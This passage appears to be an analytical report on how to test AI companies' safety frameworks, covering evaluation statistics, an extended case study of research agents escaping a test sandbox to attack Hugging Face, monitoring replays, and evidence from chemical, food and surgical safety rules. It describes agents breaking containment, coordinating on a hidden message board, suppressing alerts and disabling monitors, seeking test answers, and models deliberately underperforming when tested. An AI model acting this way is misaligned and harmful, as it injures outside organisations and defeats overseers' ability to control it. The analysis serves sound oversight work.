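For some frameworks this is manageable. In the earlier worked example on residual risk, the company met its tolerance if its evaluation never missed and its safeguard removed at least 98 per cent of the added risk. If every attack were equally dangerous, about 150 blocked attacks in a row would be enough to show that the safeguard did so. But the attacks have to be independent and resemble what real attackers would do. If a company writes 100 questions and has a computer rephrase each one 300 times, it has 30,000 questions but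 perhaps little more information than the original 100 would provide.

The same arithmetic makes evaluations much harder to validate. To show that an evaluation misses no more than 2 per cent of dangerous models, a company would have to try it on about 150 models that it already knew to be dangerous, and there aren't that many. The company could instead train models to hide an ability and count how often the evaluation finds it. But a model trained to hide something may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by itself.

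Hours are a more sensible measure than questions when testing against skilled attackers, because they drop whatever doesn't work and keep looking for something that does. Suppose expert testers spend 1,000 hours on a filter and never get through. If breaches occur at a constant rate, a group that spends another 1,000 hours could still expect up to three successes. The test is worth running because it shows that amateurs who give up after an afternoon are unlikely to succeed, but it can't show much about attackers who put in more effort than the testers did.

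### When a model recognises the test

More trials don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it is being tested. An AI that wanted to avoid restrictions could do badly on purpose in an evaluation of dangerous abilities, or behave impeccably in an evaluation of its honesty. Suppose it takes only a share $u$ of the trials for real use. Only those trials are informative about how it will behave after release, so a clean record gives an upper limit of about

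$$\frac{3}{n \times u}$$

In practice, nobody knows what share of tests a model recognizes as tests. If it recognizes nine in ten, 30,000 trials without a failure count as only 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If it recognizes all of them, the trials provide no limit.

Experimenters can check whether a model behaves differently when it sees signs that it is being tested, such as an obviously artificial company name. They can give it the same task with and without those signs, in random order. A difference in behaviour would show that the model reacts to them. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may rely on signs that the testers didn't think to vary. Comparing the test results with records of ordinary use would help for behaviour that is common enough to appear in those records.

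Uplift trials are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests than standard examinations are, which is another advantage of slow experiments over quick ones. The laboratory participants asked ordinary questions over many weeks, in their own words and with photographs of their own work, much as students would.

### Results that age

Slow experiments are at a disadvantage because models keep changing. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the treatment wasn't constant. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, companies were already selling newer models.

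Medicine has the same problem. The most rigorous studies of medical language models test the most outdated ones. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the model in the median randomised trial was 21 months old when the trial came out, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper that hasn't yet been through peer review).

An old result can still be useful if the effect changes in a predictable direction. Better models will probably give more uplift, so a trial that finds dangerous uplift in a 2025 model is a good reason to worry about a 2026 one. A trial that finds little uplift becomes less reassuring with each new release. The laboratory trial also established that about 6 or 7 per cent of novices could complete the core tasks with the internet alone. Experts had disagreed about that figure, and it should stay useful for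 longer as a baseline for future trials.

METR's idea of testing between releases depends on companies being able to act on the results. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, though it will have run a higher risk for a few months. It can't add them to a model that people have already downloaded.

### Who runs the test

Most published tests of evaluations and safeguards come from the companies whose products they assess. A company can get a convenient answer without falsifying anything, for example by stopping tests of a filter after a week of good results or by giving participants too little time to learn how to use the model. A trial can also produce a reassuring "no significant difference" simply because it was too small to detect one.

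Outside graders, such as Deloitte in Anthropic's trial, remove one source of bias, but they don't decide what gets tested or for how long. The laboratory trial went further by having an independent statistician assign participants at random and a separate committee, which didn't know who was in which group, decide who had attended enough to count. AI companies still had some involvement through the Frontier Model Forum, which helped to pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The result was reassuring for those companies, so it is particularly valuable that sceptics can check the registered plan and the published analysis code.

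Uplift trials of any kind were unusual in 2025. In July of that year, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. A grader should therefore be careful not to mark a company down for publishing an awkward result when its competitors have published no trials.

### What a result should change

An experiment should change the estimate for the link it tested, for people and models like those tested. After the laboratory trial, it is reasonable to lower estimates of how much mid-2025 models helped novices with practical virology, and METR's author reports that several people did lower their estimates of the risk. The result is not evidence about how many people would try to build a weapon, and it is only weak evidence about experts or models released since.

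The trial gives no reason to multiply the pooled estimate of 1.42 across the steps of an attack in a risk model. Multiplying it across five steps would imply that AI makes an attack nearly six times as likely to succeed ($1.42^5 \approx 5.8$), but Hong and colleagues' model puts the gain for the three core tasks together at only 1.32. Where there is an estimate for the whole sequence, a careful analyst would use it and carry its full range (0.69 to 2.35) through the calculation.

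Results that disprove a link in the causal pathway justify larger changes than results that support one. If one tester finds a technique that reliably gets past a filter, that disproves the claim that nobody can, and the company has to repair the filter or rely on something else. The claim becomes more likely if a hundred testers fail, but how much more likely is limited by how many testers there were and how hard they tried.

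Companies should decide how they will respond to a trial's result before they have it. A METR author suggests working out which results would require safeguards and having those safeguards ready, since they take months to build. For example, a company could commit to treating a model as dangerous if a trial finds that it raises novices' success rate by at least 15 percentage points. The company should also say what it will do if the trial is too small to tell whether the model has that effect, which could easily happen with 77 people in each group.

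## What do incidents and decisions at AI companies show?

No experiment covers a whole company, but events sometimes test a framework in practice. Agents escape from a test environment, or a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developers expected and somebody has to decide whether to release it. Such events can show things that tests of single links in a causal pathway leave out, such as whether staff act on a warning. They are harder to interpret than experiments because there is no control group and people who know the outcome easily believe it was inevitable.

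### How a case study tests a causal pathway

An investigator can limit this hindsight by working in a fixed order:

1. Take the version of the framework that applied before the event, and write down what should have happened if its causal story were true. "A model below this threshold can't break into a well-protected system" is a usable prediction. "We will manage risk responsibly" isn't, because it fits any outcome.
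2. Establish what happened, if possible from more than one party.
3. Mark each link in the chain as held, failed or untested.
4. Find out whether the company followed the framework, since a lapse could explain the outcome just as well as a flaw in the plan.

The last step can change the conclusion completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a framework is as likely to be sound as unsound, and that the company follows it with probability 0.8. In any year, a serious incident has a 1 per cent chance if the company follows a sound framework, and a 10 per cent chance if the framework is unsound or the company ignores it. After an incident, the probability that the framework is sound falls from 50 per cent to

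$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{(0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.1) + 0.1} \approx 0.22$$

If investigators then find that the company followed the framework, the probability falls further, to 9 per cent. If they find that the company ignored it, the probability returns to 50 per cent, because the quality of a framework doesn't affect the risk of an accident when the company ignores it. A grader could therefore learn nothing about Alder's framework from an accident at Alder, the invented company that releases models before its biologists have finished testing them.

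### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident with the fullest public record happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Most of the timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

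| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared software service |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an internal team notices some of this activity |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and the security team opens an incident |
| July 8 | After OpenAI has rebuilt the service, agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
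| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face and begin to widen their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate; agents gain administrator access to one of its own research clusters |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading public model at the time. Its agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores. They carried on because they had wrongly inferred that the grader would also check how they had found the answer.

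The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

### What should have happened under the framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity and gave no model a Critical rating until September. The framework therefore rested on the assumption that OpenAI could develop and test a High model without the safeguards required for release.

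| Link | In the incident | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Agents attacked an outside company during a test, with no malicious user | Gap: the rule for High models concentrated on release |
| Threshold | A model without a Critical rating broke into a real company | In doubt |
| Evaluation | The agents escaped while the evaluation was still running | Untested |
| Safeguard | The sandbox failed; release safeguards and monitors were off | Sandbox failed, others untested |
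| Residual risk | Harm fell far short of a catastrophe | Unknown: OpenAI had published no estimate to compare |

The threshold is the hardest link to judge. This incident came nowhere near the scale of harm the framework is meant to prevent, and nobody has refuted the claim that a High model in development can't cause a catastrophe. But that claim rested on the more practical assumption that the sandbox would contain such a model, and the incident showed that this assumption was false.

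Perhaps the research model was already Critical and OpenAI didn't know. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. What the agents did looks quite like this, but Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, and about 700 agents, by METR's count, pooled their work. If the model was Critical, the framework did require safeguards during development, and the company failed to detect the ability in time. The agents broke out of one of the tests that might have detected it.

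OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had turned off its release safeguards to measure the most that the models could do, because a filter that blocks attacks would have lowered their scores. That is a sensible reason to turn off a filter, but not a monitor that only observes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and inference (running a finished model) with tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered riskiest. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour did not run on these evaluations.

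### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

OpenAI certainly had lapses. A team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered. They fixed the service and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

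These lapses explain part of the outcome, but they count as non-adherence only if the framework required something different. The Preparedness Framework's rule for High models applied to deployment, and OpenAI was never going to deploy this model. OpenAI could have followed that rule as written and still had this incident, which makes the incident mainly a problem of credibility. However, the Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers loss of control and some internal use, so somebody could argue that it required more.

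OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in August, when it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". A grader should treat this statement with some caution, because SB 53 punishes broken commitments but not weak ones, which gives a company a legal reason to describe a failure as a gap in the rules. In this case, however, the text of the rules supports OpenAI's description.

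### The October replay

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. The software and instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack nearby infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even that reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. If half of 1,000 runs would otherwise lead to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave five attacks. In July the agents shared what they found, so a single success could have helped all the other agents.

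In October, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, as part of the work it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to stop them.

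The replay was worth doing because a monitor that missed this incident would be of little use. But while investigating the attack, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising exactly this kind of behaviour. If the October system inherited those improvements, the replay tested it on behaviour it had already been improved to recognise. Testing the monitors on an incident their builders had never seen would have been much more informative.

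Agents in a live run might also notice the monitor and try to avoid it, which agents in a recording can't do. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The replay tests the alarm but not how people respond to it. In May and July, OpenAI had warnings that staff didn't understand or pass on. It has since told responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Whether they would do so depends partly on how often the alarm is wrong. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour would also have passed the replay, but staff would soon learn to ignore it.

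Nobody has published an independent check of the result either, and OpenAI did the reconstruction itself, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. The same article describes a more promising source of evidence. OpenAI's first layer of monitoring consists of probes, simple classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. The company also sends a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes don't flag to a more careful reviewer. If that sample turned up three real problems in a month, the probes would have missed about 60 in all. This estimate would cover unfamiliar misbehaviour too, if the reviewer can recognise it.

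### A second escape

In September a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes this to a configuration error. Monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

This is a better case study than the replay because OpenAI had made a prediction. In August it said it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service couldn't by itself give a model unauthorised access to the internet. If the configuration error alone was enough to let the model out, the controls didn't provide the protection OpenAI intended. However, OpenAI was still introducing the controls and may not have applied them fully to this environment, which could explain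 the failure. Either way, isolation failed again, while the monitoring and the human response both worked on a live model.

It is still only one success. If a monitor catches a share $d$ of escapes, the chance of it catching $n$ independent escapes is $d^n$. Even if the replay and the September case both count as fair tests, a monitor with $d = 0.22$ would pass both about 5 per cent of the time, so two successes wouldn't rule out a monitor that misses most escapes. The September case also became public partly because the monitor caught it, whereas an escape that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in the record.

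### When a rule changes a decision

A company can also show its framework's worth by making a sacrifice to follow it. The best evidence would be a case where the company wrote the rule in advance, an evaluation triggered it, and the company then held back from something it would otherwise have done.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It accepted the expense of stricter security and filters without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, even though its policy at the time gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The case is fairly good evidence that evaluations can lead to safeguards, but it can't show that the filters stop a determined attacker or that Anthropic would have accepted a long delay.

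The case of GPT-6 Astra shows more clearly what a rating changes. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

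This happened less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the company might have been more careful with Astra even without the rating. But the rating seems to have had an effect of its own. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring of training and evaluations with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also required monitoring of all other inference with tools, and OpenAI says it added this after determining that the model might be Critical.

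On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI delayed parts of the release and restricted the strongest cyber features, then concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It published some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent.

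OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build traps that tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. The company also acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that an environment which seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so Astra may have avoided the traps partly because it recognised them. Models that recognise a test don't always behave better in it, however. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test works respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests.

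Good results for one model also don't necessarily carry over to its successor. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence for the framework, because managers may have used their own judgement rather than followed a written rule.

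### What the pauses add

OpenAI's pauses are similarly hard to interpret. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. After the September escape, it paused frontier reinforcement learning again and resumed on October 1. The Tribune reported that this pause lasted 11 days.

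These decisions were expensive. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference being monitored. The decisions suggest that the company will slow down after an alarming incident. But most of the affected work involved models for which OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework didn't go far enough. When managers pause work because they are worried, outsiders learn more about those managers than about what the company would do under different managers or with a competitor about to release a better model. A written rule stating which events trigger a pause and what must be true before training resumes would give outsiders more to rely on.

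### Why quiet years prove little

A company could point out that none of its models has ever caused a catastrophe. Suppose a good framework allows a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a bad one allows 2 per cent, which is twenty times as much. Three years without a catastrophe favour the good framework by a factor of only

$$\left(\frac{1 - 0.001}{1 - 0.02}\right)^3 \approx 1.06$$

A grader who began with even odds should now put the chance that the framework is the good one at about 51 per cent. The evidence would favour the good framework by ten to one only after about 120 years without a catastrophe, whereas a single catastrophe would favour the bad one by twenty to one.

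Even the factor of 1.06 is too high, because it is based on the assumption that the models were capable of causing a catastrophe in all three years. OpenAI didn't treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. If earlier models couldn't have done much damage under any framework, a grader can learn almost nothing about cyber safeguards from the years before that.

A company's public record may also omit incidents. On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that the company had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic's public record had therefore included no such breaches for three months after they began. According to NPR, Meta has also found that its systems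 broke into places they shouldn't have.

Anthropic's breaches have a simpler explanation than OpenAI's, since misconfiguring a test is a mistake in carrying out a plan that may itself have been sound. But models at both companies attacked outsiders during tests, even though the companies' frameworks are quite different, so the problem is less likely to be specific to OpenAI's rules. Any framework that assumes a test environment will keep a model with strong cyber skills contained now needs better evidence for that assumption.

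### What near misses add

Incidents that could have been much worse are more common than catastrophes, so they give graders more evidence. Suppose a good framework leads to an average of one escape a year and a bad one to four. If escapes happen independently, one year with no escapes favours the good framework by about 20 to 1 ($e^{-1}/e^{-4} = e^3 \approx 20$). A year with four escapes favours the bad one by about 13 to 1. A year without a catastrophe would barely change the odds.

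To learn from a near miss, investigators need to ask what kept it from being worse. Hugging Face's security team helped limit the damage by detecting and stopping the activity on the company's systems, as OpenAI acknowledges. The agents' goal also limited the damage, because they were looking for test answers and destroying anything would not have helped them find those. Neither the security team's response nor the agents' goal was a safeguard in OpenAI's framework. If the monitors had caught the agents on July 8, the same escape would have been evidence that a second layer works when the first one fails.

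Some of the agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. This suggests that training them to respect limits had some effect. But one agent that had first decided against running unauthorised code ran it after another agent posted a go-ahead. With hundreds of agents at work, the attack can continue even if many refuse, so a safeguard that depends on each agent's restraint has to be extremely reliable.

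Counts of near misses are hard to compare between companies because they depend on how many each company notices. If one company has ten escapes and notices nine, while another has forty and notices four, the second will report fewer despite having more. A rise in reported incidents after a company expands its monitoring may therefore reflect better detection. OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring during 2026, so its spring and autumn totals aren't directly comparable.

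### Selective disclosure

Companies also choose which events to disclose and how much of each to show. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face attack. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13. That period includes the attack itself and leaves out the warnings in May and the days after July 13, when agents were working their way into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI described both in its own account, but readers have to rely on the company for the events that matter most in judging how well it responded.

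The public record of companies' decisions is also biased, but in the other direction. It will contain too many cases where a rule worked, because a company gains some credit for announcing that it held back a dangerous model and none for announcing that managers overruled a safety team. A grader who knows of three restricted releases and no overruled warnings shouldn't conclude that companies always heed warnings.

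California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and the case may eventually fill some gaps in the public record. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. His office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, obstructing its investigation and discouraging staff from raising safety concerns. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified, and that it has cooperated with the attorney general.

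If the state proves that managers knew the test environment was unsafe, the case study would need revising, because the incident would be less an example of an unnoticed gap and more an example of a company accepting a known danger. A better framework might not have prevented that unless it also limited the managers' discretion.

The most specific allegation is that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control and how many test runs it examined. Eighty brief escapes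 in ten million runs would be much less serious than eighty attacks on outside systems in ten thousand runs.

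## What does the record of safety policies in other industries show?

AI companies have too short a history for anyone to compare the harm done under good and bad frameworks. Chemical plants, food processors and hospitals have followed written safety policies for decades, and researchers have counted the emissions, injuries and deaths that occurred under them. Some of these policies closely resemble AI safety frameworks because each company assesses its own hazards, writes its own plan and mostly checks its own work.

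### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

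The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not what results they should achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no company for failing to meet the codes.

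Three studies compared members with non-members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) and *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) looked at toxic emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) looked at accidents.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Members compared with non-members |
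|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Yearly improvement in emissions, relative to size and sector | Slower improvement |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Pollution, weighted by toxicity | 15.9% more |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents with a death or at least three people in hospital | 69.3% fewer |

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the period King and Lenox studied, so many members could truthfully have reported great progress since joining. But members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 2 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 11 for non-members.

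Companies chose whether to join, so members might have improved slowly even without the programme. They were dirtier than their peers to begin with, perhaps because a company with a poor record has more to gain from a respectable label. When King and Lenox compared the same companies before and after they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had changed status, so the estimate was imprecise.

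Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes its owner more likely to join. Researchers can then see what happens to pollution at the same company's plant in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaning up the first plant doesn't also make it cheaper to clean up the second.

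The 15.9 per cent increase they found equals nearly four years of the industry's average progress. But an earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a 95 per cent interval from a 2 per cent decrease to a 12 per cent increase. The size of any harm is therefore uncertain. The evidence more consistently shows that the programme did little or nothing to reduce pollution.

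### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution didn't

The accident result also depends heavily on the method. In the raw figures from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and non-members had 1.12. Members look safer only after the statistical model adjusts for the kind of company that joined. It estimates that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. Over the whole sample, this implies that the programme prevented about 237 accidents at plants that actually had about 126.

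A simpler method, which matches member plants with non-members that have similar measured characteristics, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 52 in total. The larger estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. It is reasonable to believe the programme prevented some accidents, but the 69 per cent figure is probably unreliable.

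Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for the two findings, if both are right. An accident costs the company money through legal liability and insurance, and managers can often make one less likely just by being more careful. The programme gave them reasons to do so by requiring chief executives to sign safety reports and explain themselves to their peers. Reducing pollution, by contrast, usually meant buying new equipment, and the law didn't regulate some of the pollutants. The programme seems to have worked where compliance was already close to being in companies' interest.

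This matters for AI because a company's losses can be very different from the public's. A framework might be good at stopping a rival from stealing a model's weights but do little about a risk that falls mainly on people outside the company.

Neither finding is conclusive about Responsible Care, which has required third-party certification since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Researchers also disagree about other voluntary pollution programmes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a literature in which some researchers find such programmes quite effective and others find them useless or even counterproductive. After the 2010 BP oil spill, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers copy Responsible Care, although, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, there was no empirical evidence at the time that it reduced accidents.

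### Rules that make companies write their own plans

A government can also require companies to study their hazards and write plans for controlling them, without prescribing particular equipment or results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which is named after this approach, argues that it makes most sense when companies differ a lot or their technology keeps changing, and when the regulator can't easily measure the harm. All of these conditions hold for AI.

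The main example is food safety. Since the 1990s, US rules have required many food processors to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each one, and decide what to do if it is exceeded. Enforcement was difficult because the Food and Drug Administration could inspect each fish processor only once a year, and looked at one product line per visit. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply.

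Meat inspectors, by contrast, were at the plants all the time, but they had the expertise to judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected reviewing all the plans to take up to five more years. An inspector who can check only whether a plan is followed would catch Alder, the invented AI company that ignores its sound framework, but would pass Birch, which faithfully follows a bad one.

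Coglianese and Lazer also show how a rule can discourage a company from looking for hazards. Suppose a study of its own processes has a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that saves the company $1 million, and a 10 per cent chance of finding a hazard that costs $2 million to fix. If the regulator will enforce whatever the company finds, the expected value of the study is

$$0.1 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = -0.1$$

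or a loss of $100,000, before counting the cost of the study. The company does better by not looking. If it has to look, it does better by leaving the expensive hazard out of the plan, especially when an inspector is unlikely to find it.

California's SB 53 could create a similar incentive, since it punishes broken commitments but not weak ones. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that enforcing plans works only if the regulator can check how they were made. That would mean letting someone outside the company see the threat models it considered and rejected, as well as those it published.

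Despite these problems, planning rules seem to have done some good. Fourteen states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this to study their effect across just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants covered by the rules reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Weight is a crude measure, since a plant can reduce it by using less of a heavy but fairly mild chemical. States that adopted the rules may also have differed from the others in ways that are hard to adjust for. But such rules typically apply to every plant above a certain size or level of chemical use, so self-selection is less of a problem here than in the studies of Responsible Care.

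Massachusetts required companies to have a plan certified by a state-authorised planner, but didn't require them to carry it out. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had still carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Some of those projects presumably saved money in ways nobody had looked for before. An AI company will sometimes find safeguards that save money too, but it is unlikely to carry out a plan to delay a profitable model unless it has to.

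### Random inspections

The clearest evidence comes from random workplace safety inspections in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales or the firms' survival.

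Because companies were selected for inspection at random, the researchers didn't need a statistical model of which companies would volunteer. The estimated effect is also much smaller than the 69 per cent from the accident study. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of very large benefits that appear only after heavy statistical adjustment.

The study tested the effect of an outside inspection rather than the quality of a written policy, so it is useful evidence on adherence but only indirect evidence on credibility. An inspection can get a company to put a guard on a dangerous machine, but inspecting an AI company won't help much if nobody knows what safeguards it should have.

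### A checklist that worked in the pilot

A safety measure can also do well in a trial but show no clear effect once everybody has to use it. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's checklist pause at three points in an operation to confirm things like the patient's identity and the site of the incision. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

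Ontario then told its hospitals to use a checklist and publicly report how often they did. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

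The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect an effect like the pilot's. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the pilot, there would have been about 400 after adoption, but the adjusted rate implies about 690. The study doesn't prove that the checklist was useless, because the 95 per cent interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. If the small observed fall was real, it amounted to more than 60 fewer deaths in three months.

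One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that the checklist probably failed because staff didn't really use it, even though hospitals reported using it almost every time. If proper use reduces deaths by a share $e$, and teams use it properly in a share $u$ of operations, the overall reduction is about

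$$u \times e$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper use prevents 40 per cent of deaths. Deaths would then fall by 36 per cent in a pilot where 90 per cent of operations had proper use, but by only 8 per cent across a province where 20 per cent did, which is close to what Ontario observed.

However, the pilot may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, the staff knew that researchers were watching them, and the hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. Ontario's results would look the same if the checklist prevents 8 per cent of deaths and every team used it properly. A third possibility is that Ontario's hospitals were already doing most of the checks. Death rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so somebody would have to watch teams in the operating theatre.

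The same could happen with an AI safeguard. The team that invents a monitoring system will take its alerts seriously and fix the system when it goes wrong. If a regulator then requires every developer to have one, some will install it without assigning anyone to read the alerts. A good result at the first company is therefore weak evidence that the system will work at others, and a company's statement that it uses the system is not much stronger evidence.

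### A safety case that missed the fault

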